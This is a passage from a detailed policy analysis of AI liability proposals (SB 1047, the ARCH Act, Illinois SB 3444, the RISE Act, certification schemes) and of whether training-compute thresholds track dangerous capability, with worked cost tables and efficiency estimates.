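Its successor, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), is both broader and more lenient. It drops the compute and cost thresholds, so it would apply to anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system, and it would let users sue as well as bystanders. But it makes the two defenses "absolute", so they would also defeat claims under the common law and existing statutes. A developer who built a model carelessly could not be liable if the model had behaved as well as a careful human would. The defenses also still refer to a "covered model", a term the bill no longer defines.

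The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) opposed H 8052, arguing that the original developer of a model has little or no knowledge of, or control over, how others use it. LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026) lists no action after the bill's introduction in February 2026.

Ramakrishnan would extend negligence law to cases like the phishing agent. Existing law often gives no remedy for purely financial or emotional injuries, so he would have courts recognize a duty of care when a model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong. When a model plainly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a child to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. The developer could still defend itself by showing that it had been careful. This would make carelessness easier to prove while preserving the incentive to take care.

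### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act (ARCH Act), a template bill published in July 2026, imposes strict liability for the largest harms and does not exempt misuse. It declares developing and releasing frontier models abnormally dangerous, so courts in a state that adopted it would not have to decide whether they are. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) rejects a reasonable care standard on the grounds that the public cannot trust the most powerful AI companies to take such care.

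Under the Future of Life Institute's text, a harm is catastrophic if it involves 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths and injuries do not have to come from a single event, so a developer's models reach the threshold if they cause 100 separate deaths in twelve months. If courts accepted that a developer's chatbots had caused 100 suicides in a year, those deaths would count as a catastrophic harm, although SB 1047 was written with very different events in mind.

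The Act combines a compute threshold with a capability test. A company is a frontier developer if it has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. A frontier model is one that can work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and can cause catastrophic harm. The Act has no cost threshold. The compute figure is in brackets, so each state can choose its own.

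The 10^26 threshold applies to the company's largest training run, not the model that does the damage, so a company that has crossed it once could also be liable for its smaller models. The capability test may exclude few models after a catastrophe, because a model that caused one was evidently capable of it. The test would matter more before release, when a company wants to know whether the Act applies to its model.

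Liability extends along the "chain of development", which includes the frontier developers that trained the original model, substantially fine-tuned it or released its weights. It is joint and several, so victims can collect the full amount from any one of them. That developer can then seek contributions from the others according to their share in causing the harm. Suppose one frontier developer releases open weights, a second fine-tunes them and the result causes $5 billion of harm. If the second company is bankrupt, the first pays everything. If the fine-tuner is instead a startup that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations, it is exempt from the Act and the first company again pays. Under SB 1047, a fine-tuner above both of the bill's thresholds would have been a developer with its own duties.

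The Act makes the developer of an open-weight model strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" within five years of release, including harm from models that others derive from the original. The time limit gives open-weight developers some certainty, but it is unclear how much, because the Act's general rule has no time limit and does not require the harm to be foreseeable, and the chain of development includes anyone who released the weights. A court could read the five-year clause as a special limit for open models, which would leave an open-weight developer better off than a closed one after five years. It could also read the clause as an additional source of liability, which would leave the open-weight developer exposed indefinitely.

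The Act also has no equivalent of SB 1047's exclusion for information that was already public. A developer could argue that its model did not cause a harm that would have happened anyway, but it would have to rely on general principles of causation.

Victims could sue under the Act themselves, unlike under SB 1047. The Attorney General could seek injunctions and penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap when the harm involved critical infrastructure. The Act does not require insurance, even though, according to its findings, the harm may be too large for victims or downstream companies to absorb or insure against. Joint liability helps victims find someone able to pay, but Weil estimates that it would raise the amount of harm that companies can compensate by less than a factor of ten. A small developer acting alone would have the same reason to gamble as the $1 billion company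 in the table.

### Is "reasonable" too vague?

Techdirt's *SB 1047: California's Recipe For AI Stagnation* objects that nobody knows what reasonable care means for a frontier model, so developers could face endless court battles over whether they had done enough. TheZvi replies that the word "reasonable" appears throughout American law and that everyone else manages to live with it. The standard also favors developers because it accounts for the cost of precautions and lets companies choose their own methods. The obvious alternatives are a government checklist or strict liability, which most of the bill's opponents would have liked less.

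The reply is right about the law but overlooks a difference between AI and older industries. A surgeon accused of negligence can call other surgeons to describe normal practice, and courts have decided thousands of similar cases. Frontier developers are few, and their safety methods are new. Because catastrophes are rare, courts would have few chances to clarify the standard. A jury deciding the first case would also already know that the release had ended in disaster. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, has argued that it is too early to rely on tort law for AI because norms are still forming. Weil draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that regulators need some agreement about the size of a risk before they can write rules, whereas liability only requires courts to assign the cost of harm that has occurred.

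In the example above, a careful developer pays nothing for an accident and a careless one may pay $5 billion. A company that doesn't know where a court would draw the line between the two has a reason to spend more on safeguards than they are worth, or to cancel a useful release. Open-weight developers face the most uncertainty, because people disagree about whether releasing a powerful model's weights can be reasonable at all.

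Strict liability would remove disputes over whether the developer took reasonable care, but courts would still have other questions to decide. Under the ARCH Act, they would have to determine what caused the harm and, for open weights, whether that harm was foreseeable. Rhode Island's bill would have required them to decide what a careful human would have done in the model's place, which may be no easier than judging the developer's care.

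Vagueness is therefore a fair criticism of negligence law as applied to frontier AI, but a weak reason to have opposed SB 1047, because developers faced the same standard without the bill. Its published protocols and yearly audits would gradually have shown what careful companies do, and the Government Operations Agency would have issued guidance on preventing critical harms. The veto prevented these measures from clarifying the standard.

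## Safe harbors and immunity

A developer deciding whether to release a model can rarely be sure what a court would later consider reasonable care. With a safe harbor, it can know in advance what it has to do to be protected. American legislators have used four designs:

- **Exemption by capability.** A developer that shows its model lacks certain dangerous abilities escapes most of a statute's duties.
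- **Presumption of care.** Courts assume that a developer was careful if it met stated conditions, but the other side can still prove that it was not.
- **Complete defense.** A developer that holds a certificate or follows a recognized standard wins the case even if it was careless.
- **Immunity short of recklessness.** A developer that meets the conditions pays only for harm it caused intentionally or recklessly.

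### SB 1047's limited duty exemption

The March 2024 version of SB 1047 let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination", which later versions renamed a limited duty exemption. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. The developer also had to leave a safety margin and account for later modifications to the model.

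A developer could claim the exemption before training. To do so, it had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury and send its reasons to a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division. Since there was no model to test yet, the developer had to argue by comparison. Later versions of the bill let it show that the planned model would be weaker than an existing one that was either exempt itself or both outside the bill's scope and plainly harmless. If one company had tested a large model and found it safe, a competitor planning a weaker model could rely on that result.

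A developer that couldn't make such an argument had to meet the bill's duties during training and then test the finished model. If the developer could then rule out hazardous capabilities, it certified this to the Division, along with its methods and results, and no longer had to meet the remaining duties.

Under SB 1047, a developer that made a good-faith error in determining that its model was exempt would still have counted as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements. An unreasonable determination would not have been protected. The threat of perjury would have applied only to statements the developer knew to be false. The exemption covered only SB 1047's own duties, so anyone injured by an exempt model could still have sued for negligence.

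The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption in June 2024, probably because it depended on the definition of "hazardous capability", which the committee deleted at the same time.

Removing the exemption raised costs for developers of large but harmless models while adding little safety. But it also removed a strong incentive to run weak tests, because developers could no longer escape nearly all their duties by finding their own models harmless.

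### Presumptions and the NIST framework

Colorado's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act includes a presumption of care, although it deals with discrimination rather than catastrophes. It requires developers of systems that influence decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Under the act as originally passed, courts presume that a developer took such care if it met the disclosure and documentation requirements, but the state's Attorney General can rebut the presumption.

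A presumption that the developer took reasonable care would change less than it seems to in an ordinary negligence suit, because the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness. Its effect would depend on how much more evidence a court required to overcome it. SB 1047's final text favored developers less, since it made a good safety protocol relevant evidence of care but created no presumption.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026 and prohibits, among other things, developing AI systems intended to encourage self-harm or crime. A company is not liable under the act for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's risk management framework for generative AI or another recognized framework.

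The defense applies only to violations of the act, which only the Texas Attorney General can enforce, so a developer sued by the victims of a catastrophe could not use it. NIST's framework would also make a poor basis for a broader defense, because it describes how to identify and manage risks but doesn't set a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. A company could follow every step and still release a dangerous model.

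### Certification under SB 813

California's SB 813 would give certified developers a defense against lawsuits brought by victims. Haykel describes the version amended on May 1, 2025, and the bill was still a proposal that August. The Attorney General would license private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. Developers could volunteer for an audit of how well they had reduced serious risks, such as cyberattacks and catastrophes.

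A certified developer would have an affirmative defense when sued in California for personal injury or property damage, which normally defeats a claim even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. The certifier could suspend or revoke the certificate, and would have to publish a yearly report on safety tools and remaining risks. The Attorney General could withdraw the certifier's license for reasons such as industry capture or obsolete methods.

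Haykel raises several objections. Certifiers would depend on developers for their income, so they might compete by being lenient. An audit could become outdated within weeks or months as models improved. The Attorney General might also lack the technical knowledge to recognize a certifier that was using obsolete methods.

Lenient certifiers seem the most serious danger, because a certificate would protect even a careless developer. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Haykel also worries that reckless or poorly funded developers would stay out of a voluntary scheme. That problem is smaller because a developer without a certificate would remain fully liable under existing law.

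### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act on June 12, 2025. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The bill (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025) would make developers immune from civil liability for errors their products make when a "learned professional" uses the products to serve a client. Haykel lists physicians, lawyers, engineers and financial advisors as examples.

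Suppose a radiologist relies on a model that misses a tumor. The patient could still sue the radiologist, but could sue the developer only if it had been reckless or had acted willfully. In return for this protection, the developer would have to publish three things before deployment:

- a model card describing the product's training data, tests, performance, intended uses and limitations;
- a model specification, which covers how the developer designed the product to behave;
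- clear documentation for professionals about known limitations and failures and the uses for which the product is suitable.

The developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would have 30 days to update the documents after deploying a new version or discovering a new and material kind of failure. A developer that missed the deadline would lose its immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused.

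This bargain makes some sense when a trained professional reviews the model's output before it might hurt someone. A radiologist, for example, can check the scan, knows the patient and usually carries malpractice insurance. But the professional can guard only against failures that the documents disclose. The bill requires a model card to be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers, which is a low standard if the peers' cards are vague. Haykel also objects that the industry has no settled standards yet.

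The RISE Act would have little effect on the misuse that concerned SB 1047's supporters, such as terrorism, because its immunity applies only when a professional uses a model to serve a client. It could still apply to some very large accidents. If an engineer used a model to design controls for an electricity company and the model's error blacked out a region, the developer would probably be immune. The immunity would override state law, including any strict liability statute, except for claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

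### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois's SB 3444 offered immunity for catastrophes themselves. Senator Bill Cunningham filed it on February 4, 2026. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, a developer would not have been liable for a critical harm if it met three conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety and security protocol on its website and followed it "prior to the release" of the model.
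- It published a transparency report at release that summarized its test results and the steps it had taken to address any risks.

Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. A developer that overlooks a test any competent company would have run is usually negligent. It is probably reckless if it releases a model after its own tests show that the model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent. Even a very careless developer may not be reckless if it never recognized the danger.

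#### What the documents had to contain

The protocol had to summarize, at a high level, the developer's tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity. It also had to explain whether and how the developer would use outside assessors, so a company could apparently have met this requirement by stating that it would use none. For each risk threshold, the developer had to describe the actions it "may take" if a model crossed the threshold, but didn't have to promise to withhold the model.

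The bill allowed redactions to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Unlike the RISE Act, it allowed them even for trade secrets that bear on safety. The developer had to follow the protocol only until release, so a developer that promised to watch for misuse afterward and then didn't would still have met this condition.

A developer did not have to publish either document for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially, in capabilities or risks of critical harm, from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

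#### Other ways to qualify

A developer that had produced a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. The text required only this agreement and did not address whether the developer followed the requirements.

A developer could also have qualified for the safe harbor through an agreement with a US federal agency. The agreement had to give the agency access to the developer's models, provide for evaluations of dangers such as cyber and biological risks, and let the government release information about its evaluations of models already publicly available. The developer had to certify the agreement to the Illinois Attorney General. A false certification would have violated the act, but the bill set no penalty.

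These alternatives were badly drafted. A developer that used one "shall be deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which also contains the recklessness condition. Read literally, this wording would have allowed a reckless developer to gain immunity by signing a testing agreement, but a court would probably have treated the agreement as a substitute for only the two publishing conditions.

Under the Illinois bill, complying with another state's substantially similar framework also counted as compliance. California's SB 53 already required large developers to publish safety frameworks, so some companies might have gained immunity in Illinois with documents they had to write anyway. Illinois would then have given up its residents' negligence claims for almost no new information.

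The protection would have ended if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. Illinois could not have stopped courts in other states from applying their own law, so a developer whose model caused a national catastrophe would still have faced lawsuits elsewhere.

#### The dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI supported the bill. According to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, the company argued that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI also pointed to its work on safety legislation in California and New York and hoped that state laws would inform a national framework.

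According to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical blog post, OpenAI had made a related proposal the year before. It wrote to Governor Newsom in August 2025 that developers complying with emerging federal and international frameworks should have a safe harbor from California's regulations. Writing slightly different safety documents for each state wastes effort, which is a reasonable argument for letting one government accept another's paperwork, but it doesn't justify exempting a company that has filed the paperwork from liability for its own negligence.

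Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This was close to accurate for most catastrophes but overstated the immunity, since reckless developers would have remained liable and ordinary law would still have applied to smaller harms.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set a very low standard. Courts usually don't consider a company's state of mind when its activity is highly dangerous, and proving that a company intended a harm involving AI would be very hard. Weil called the required documents a very weak condition for near-total protection. Munis added that the bill had no means of enforcing the safety plans. The bill's text supports this, since a developer that ignored its protocol would have lost its immunity but faced no fine.

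The experts Munis consulted expected the bill to fail. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI MODEL SAFETY* (2026) shows repeated deadline extensions and no committee vote before the Senate returned the bill to the Assignments Committee on May 22. The same month, the legislature passed SB 315, which requires outside audits. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026).

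### Who would still buy a $20 million safeguard?

The table shows the average cost of each choice in the earlier example, where a model has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of harm and a $20 million safeguard would reduce that chance to 0.2%. It assumes that the developer can pay the full damages, that certification costs $2 million and, except where a row indicates otherwise, that courts always recognize carelessness.

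| Rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence with no safe harbor | $50 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Exemption from a statute's duties only | $50 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Presumption of care that victims overcome 30% of the time | $15 million | $20 million | No |
| Complete defense, if the certifier requires the safeguard | $50 million | $22 million | Yes |
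| Complete defense, if the certifier does not require it | $2 million | $22 million | No |
| SB 3444, if skipping the safeguard is negligent | $0 | $20 million | No |
| SB 3444, if skipping the safeguard is reckless | $50 million | $20 million | Yes |

The exemption in early versions of SB 1047 leaves the developer's incentive to buy the safeguard unchanged because victims could still sue for negligence. With a presumption, buying the safeguard saves the developer money only if victims would overcome the presumption more than 40% of the time, the same break-even point as before.

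Certification replaces the court's judgment with the certifier's. This works well if the certifier knows about a safeguard and requires it. Otherwise, the developer has no financial reason to adopt the safeguard, even when the developer knows about it and the certifier doesn't.

Under SB 3444, a developer is not liable for critical harm resulting from a merely negligent omission. If it skips a safeguard, it might save $20 million while exposing other people to $40 million of additional expected harm. The developer might still buy the safeguard to protect its reputation or comply with another law, but it would no longer need to do so to avoid liability for the catastrophe.

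Under SB 3444, a developer would have lost its immunity if it released a model without a safeguard that its protocol included, but not if the protocol had never mentioned the safeguard. A cautious lawyer would therefore have advised developers to promise as little as the bill allowed.

Studying a risk could also have weakened a developer's legal position. A developer that had calculated the figures in this example and still skipped the safeguard might well be reckless, while one that had never studied the risk would more likely be negligent. The bill would have reduced the advantage of not studying the risk by requiring a summary of tests for foreseeable harms, but it set no standard for how thorough the tests had to be.

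### The case for safe harbors

Supporters of safe harbors can reply that the table assumes courts judge care correctly. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a jury wrongly finds the developer careless when an accident happens despite the safeguard. A developer that buys the safeguard then faces a 1-in-2,500 chance of a $5 billion judgment, for an average cost of $2 million. That would not stop many profitable releases, but a company that such a judgment would bankrupt may care more about the worst case than the average.

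Insurance could cover this risk, but an insurer that cannot predict what juries will consider careless may refuse to sell it or charge far more than $2 million. A policy would be easier to price if the developer's liability depended on holding a certificate, and the audits would give the insurer information about the risk.

Immunity removes most of the developer's liability rather than just making it insurable, so victims bear the loss themselves. When Congress restricted lawsuits against childhood vaccine manufacturers in 1986, it also provided for injured people to be compensated from a fund financed by a tax on vaccines. SB 3444 had no such fund. Haykel discusses similar no-fault compensation for harm from AI agents and suggests looking for ways to combine it with the other approaches.

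Haykel also presents the argument that immunity would make it safer for developers to give auditors access. This is a good reason to offer immunity for candid information that no statute can specify in advance, such as an engineer's doubts about a test, but a weak reason to offer it for the high-level summaries in SB 3444. California and New York obtained similar documents by requiring them and fining companies that don't comply, without taking away anyone's right to sue.

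Of the designs above, certification seems the most promising for a developer that wants certainty, provided the certifier is independent of the companies it audits and updates its requirements quickly. A certificate that created a presumption instead of a complete defense would be safer, because a victim could still win by showing that the certifier had missed something obvious.

### Can open-weight developers qualify?

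Many safety measures work only if the developer runs the model and can monitor how people use it. Developers that publish their weights could not qualify for a safe harbor that required such monitoring, so it would give them another reason to keep models closed.

SB 3444 required a monitoring plan only "to the extent that the frontier model is deployed by the developer", so a company that only published the weights had no monitoring to describe. Its cybersecurity requirement covered unreleased weights, and the developer had to follow the protocol only before release. An open-weight developer could therefore have met every condition for immunity even though it could never withdraw a dangerous copy. Qualifying through EU requirements would probably have been harder, because the EU's code of practice expects developers of the most capable models to keep monitoring them after release.

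The limited duty exemption in SB 1047 suited open weights better in principle, because it depended on what the model could do. An open-weight developer had to show that its model would lack hazardous capabilities even after experts had fine-tuned it. It could then release the weights without monitoring anyone. But if the developer was wrong, it had to stop operating the model to keep its protection, which it could not do for copies on other people's computers.

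The same problem arises with certificates. Suppose a certifier finds a flaw in a model and suspends its certificate. A closed developer can repair the model and apply again, but an open-weight developer cannot repair the copies already in circulation. If the defense depends on whether the developer held a certificate at release, it may protect the developer even after the model is known to be dangerous. If it depends on whether the certificate was valid when the injury occurred, the developer can lose its protection because of a flaw it cannot correct.

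The RISE Act's conditions are easier to meet because they concern documentation. An open-weight developer can publish a warning within 30 days of discovering a new failure, even though it cannot ensure that every hospital that downloaded the model reads it.

An open-weight developer can therefore satisfy most of these conditions, but largely because the bills require little after release. The law could compensate for the lack of monitoring by requiring more before release, including tests of what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. SB 3444 did not specifically require such tests.

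### The Trump administration's position in autumn 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15, 2026, that AI companies were asking for a liability exemption and that Congress should refuse, according to *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026). He argued that holding developers liable for what they build is the best way to guarantee safety.

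Bessent was responding partly to an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged companies to slow the development of more powerful models. Amodei asked for something narrower than Bessent suggested. Bracken reports that Amodei wanted a federal waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked toward voluntary standards. The waiver presumably concerned antitrust law, which competitors can violate by agreeing to limit what they produce. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 fits Bessent's description much better.

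Bessent repeated his position on CNBC the following week. He promised that the government would not become a "liability shield" and added that companies could slow down whenever they wanted (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

Refusing immunity does not guarantee that anyone will pay damages. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (October 2026) reported that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, considered existing liability laws more effective than new rules. Legal experts doubted that those laws were strong enough. Few precedents establish how careful developers must be or how to divide responsibility between a developer and the business using its model. The administration was relying on courts to settle questions that SB 1047 and its successors had tried to answer by statute.

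Trump formed a task force called the Super Intelligence Force in late September, and on October 9 it warned developers to disclose security incidents immediately or face consequences. Its officials took a softer approach at a White House meeting on November 12, urging federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, attributes this account to an unnamed administration official. The task force officials feared that the threat of regulatory action was discouraging companies from sharing important information.

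This was a much smaller concession than SB 3444's. It concerned action by federal agencies, and Eastland does not report any proposal to restrict lawsuits by victims. American aviation has a similar arrangement. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential NASA program can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but an injured passenger can still sue. The comparison also suggests that agencies following the advice should reduce penalties only for companies that report promptly. This gives companies a reason to disclose, whereas reducing penalties for everyone would give the same benefit to a company that hides an incident.

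## Whether training compute predicts dangerous capability

SB 1047, SB 3444, the ARCH Act and Rhode Island's first bill have very different legal consequences for frontier AI developers, but all use a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute to help determine which developers they cover. That makes sense only if models trained with more compute are more likely to be able to cause a catastrophe.

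### Evidence that compute matters

Training a model with more compute reduces its errors in predicting text, and researchers can forecast the reduction fairly well using regularities called scaling laws. A model that predicts text better usually also writes better code and answers harder science questions, which could allow someone who misuses it to do more damage. Heim and Koessler divide this argument into three steps, from compute to prediction error, from error to capability and from capability to risk, and concede that none is exact. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

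The link to general capability is the best supported. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. They found that capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the rate at which capability rises with added compute, and b reflects the quality of the developer's methods and data. The estimate of k, based on three families of Meta's Llama models, is about 0.17. Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 0.39 points, a little more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same scale.

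Under this formula, the score does not jump at 10^26 operations. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations would score only 0.03 points higher than one trained with 9 × 10^25 by the same methods, but only the first would cross the compute threshold.

Frontier companies still behave as if compute matters a great deal. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and describes progress as "dominated by scale". Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, argued on this basis that new dangers would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute.

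Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer can deliberately make a model do badly on a test while keeping its abilities, but a developer that cuts training compute without improving its methods gets a worse model.

### A line for scrutiny or a line for liability

Heim and Koessler recommend using compute thresholds as a first filter. A model above the threshold would face tests and a risk assessment, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which investigates a contaminant further only if its concentration exceeds a set level. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly describes the thresholds as a way to select models for capability tests, reporting and incident monitoring.

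Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare three kinds of threshold:

- A **compute threshold** is the furthest from actual harm and the easiest to measure.
- A **capability threshold** is closer to harm. It might be the point at which a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen.
- A **risk threshold** limits the harm itself, for example by forbidding a release that would raise the chance of a terrorist obtaining a biological weapon by more than a stated amount.

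American aviation regulators use a risk threshold. They want failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely to occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model reliably enough for such a rule. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

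Heim and Koessler write that tort law, by contrast, "should of course not hinge on compute thresholds". A regulator using a filter has to guess what a model might do, but a court hears the case after the harm has happened. If a model has helped someone black out a city, the court learns little more about the model's abilities from its training compute.

Mistakes also have different consequences when a compute threshold affects liability instead of only selecting models for assessment. If a filter selects a harmless model, its developer has to do an unnecessary assessment. Under a strict liability law that starts at 10^26 operations, victims of a disaster caused by a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 could recover damages without proving carelessness, but victims of an identical disaster caused by a model trained with 9 × 10^25 would have to prove it. Under SB 3444, a compute threshold would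 have helped decide whether victims lost their negligence claims.

A compute threshold has some use in a liability law because it lets developers and insurers tell in advance whether the law applies, and lets small companies stay clear of it. These are reasons to limit who bears the law's burden, and they hold even if compute is a poor measure of danger.

Courts may also consider compute without any statute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published by LawAI, suggests that courts applying existing law might treat it as a sign of how much risk a system poses. A jury could reasonably expect more testing from a company that spent $200 million on a training run than from a student. Compute would be one piece of evidence among many.

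How well training compute predicts dangerous capability matters less for SB 1047, because crossing its compute threshold did not make a developer liable unless the developer also breached a duty. Rhode Island's first bill relied much more heavily on its threshold, because a developer above the threshold could be liable even if it had not itself been careless.

### Hooker's critique

The best-known critique of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published in July 2024, when she led the research arm of the language model developer Cohere. Hooker (2024) calls the thresholds shortsighted and predicts that they will probably fail to reduce risk.

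Much of the evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best score for a model with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker attributes such gains to better data and to improvements made after the main stage of training.

These comparisons count parameters, which can exaggerate the difference in compute. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the formula given earlier, Llama's training took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon's roughly 4 × 10^24. Llama, the better model, had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of the compute. The comparison still supports Hooker's argument, but less strongly.

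Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Scaling laws forecast a model's average error in predicting text, but specific abilities improve less regularly. Coding ability has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while some other abilities have improved erratically. A legislator worried about biological weapons needs to know about one specific ability, and the average error may be of little use for predicting it.

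Another objection is that compute does not reflect safety training. Two models can be trained with the same number of operations even though only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests. This objection is weaker for open-weight models, because users can cheaply remove the refusals.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one, so that regulators examine the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models on an index of several measures. The European Union similarly defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60 percent of the median. A relative threshold could work for allocating inspectors, but it would suit liability badly. A developer could not know whether it was covered until it saw what its competitors released, and some models would always be covered, even in a year when none was dangerous.

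### The same capability for less compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls improving efficiency the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance. As methods and data improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of capability. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the requirement falls about sixfold a year, but their results for three model families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho revised the guess to about tenfold a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

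If a dangerous ability initially requires 10^26 operations, these rates give the following requirements two years later. The costs are based on the example chip from earlier at a constant $2 an hour.

| Annual fall in the compute needed | Operations needed after two years | Cost of that compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Ho's 2026 range) | 2.5 × 10^25 | $35 million |
| 6 times (2025 study) | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.9 million |
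| 10 times (Ho's 2026 best guess) | 1 × 10^24 | $1.4 million |
| 50 times (high end of Ho's 2026 range) | 4 × 10^22 | $56,000 |

Under the best-guess estimate, the training compute required for the ability falls by a factor of 100 (10 × 10). A threshold fixed at 10^26 would by then be 100 times too high to cover every model with the ability. Even the figure in the most conservative row is well below both of SB 1047's thresholds.

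The estimates are uncertain because companies seldom disclose their training compute and because developers can tune models to do well on the tests that researchers use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives higher figures. It looks at the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and finds that the compute required falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, depending on how it combines the data.

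Small developers may not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger: adopting the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and better balancing model size and data. If so, part of the apparent progress came from using more compute. But the study extrapolated from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI notes that the study's explanation also fits recent progress poorly, because models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

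A legislature could lower the threshold as efficiency improves, but at the best-guess rate of improvement it would soon be regulating training runs that cost $1.4 million. Heim and Koessler add that efficiency gains set only the fastest pace at which a threshold might need to fall. If hospitals, banks and power companies get better at resisting attacks, a given capability becomes less dangerous, and the threshold can fall more slowly or rise.

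#### Distillation

A developer can also save compute by training its model on text generated by a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

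The reduction in compute can be much larger for a single skill. DeepSeek's R1 scored 97% on a mathematics test and 72% on graduate-level science questions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from another company, further trained on R1's answers, still scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. This matters for the bills because they cover narrow abilities. It isn't clear whether helping someone make a weapon is more like the mathematics or the science, but small distilled models tend to be worse at recalling facts, and biological work requires a lot of factual knowledge.

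SB 1047's definitions would probably not have covered a distilled model. It is not a copy of the stronger model, so it would not have been a derivative, and it could be far too small to be a covered model itself.

#### Compute spent in use

Users can improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. If a model finds a working software exploit 5% of the time, a hacker who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. Repeated attempts work when the user can check each one quickly, as with software, but help much less when each one takes weeks in a laboratory.

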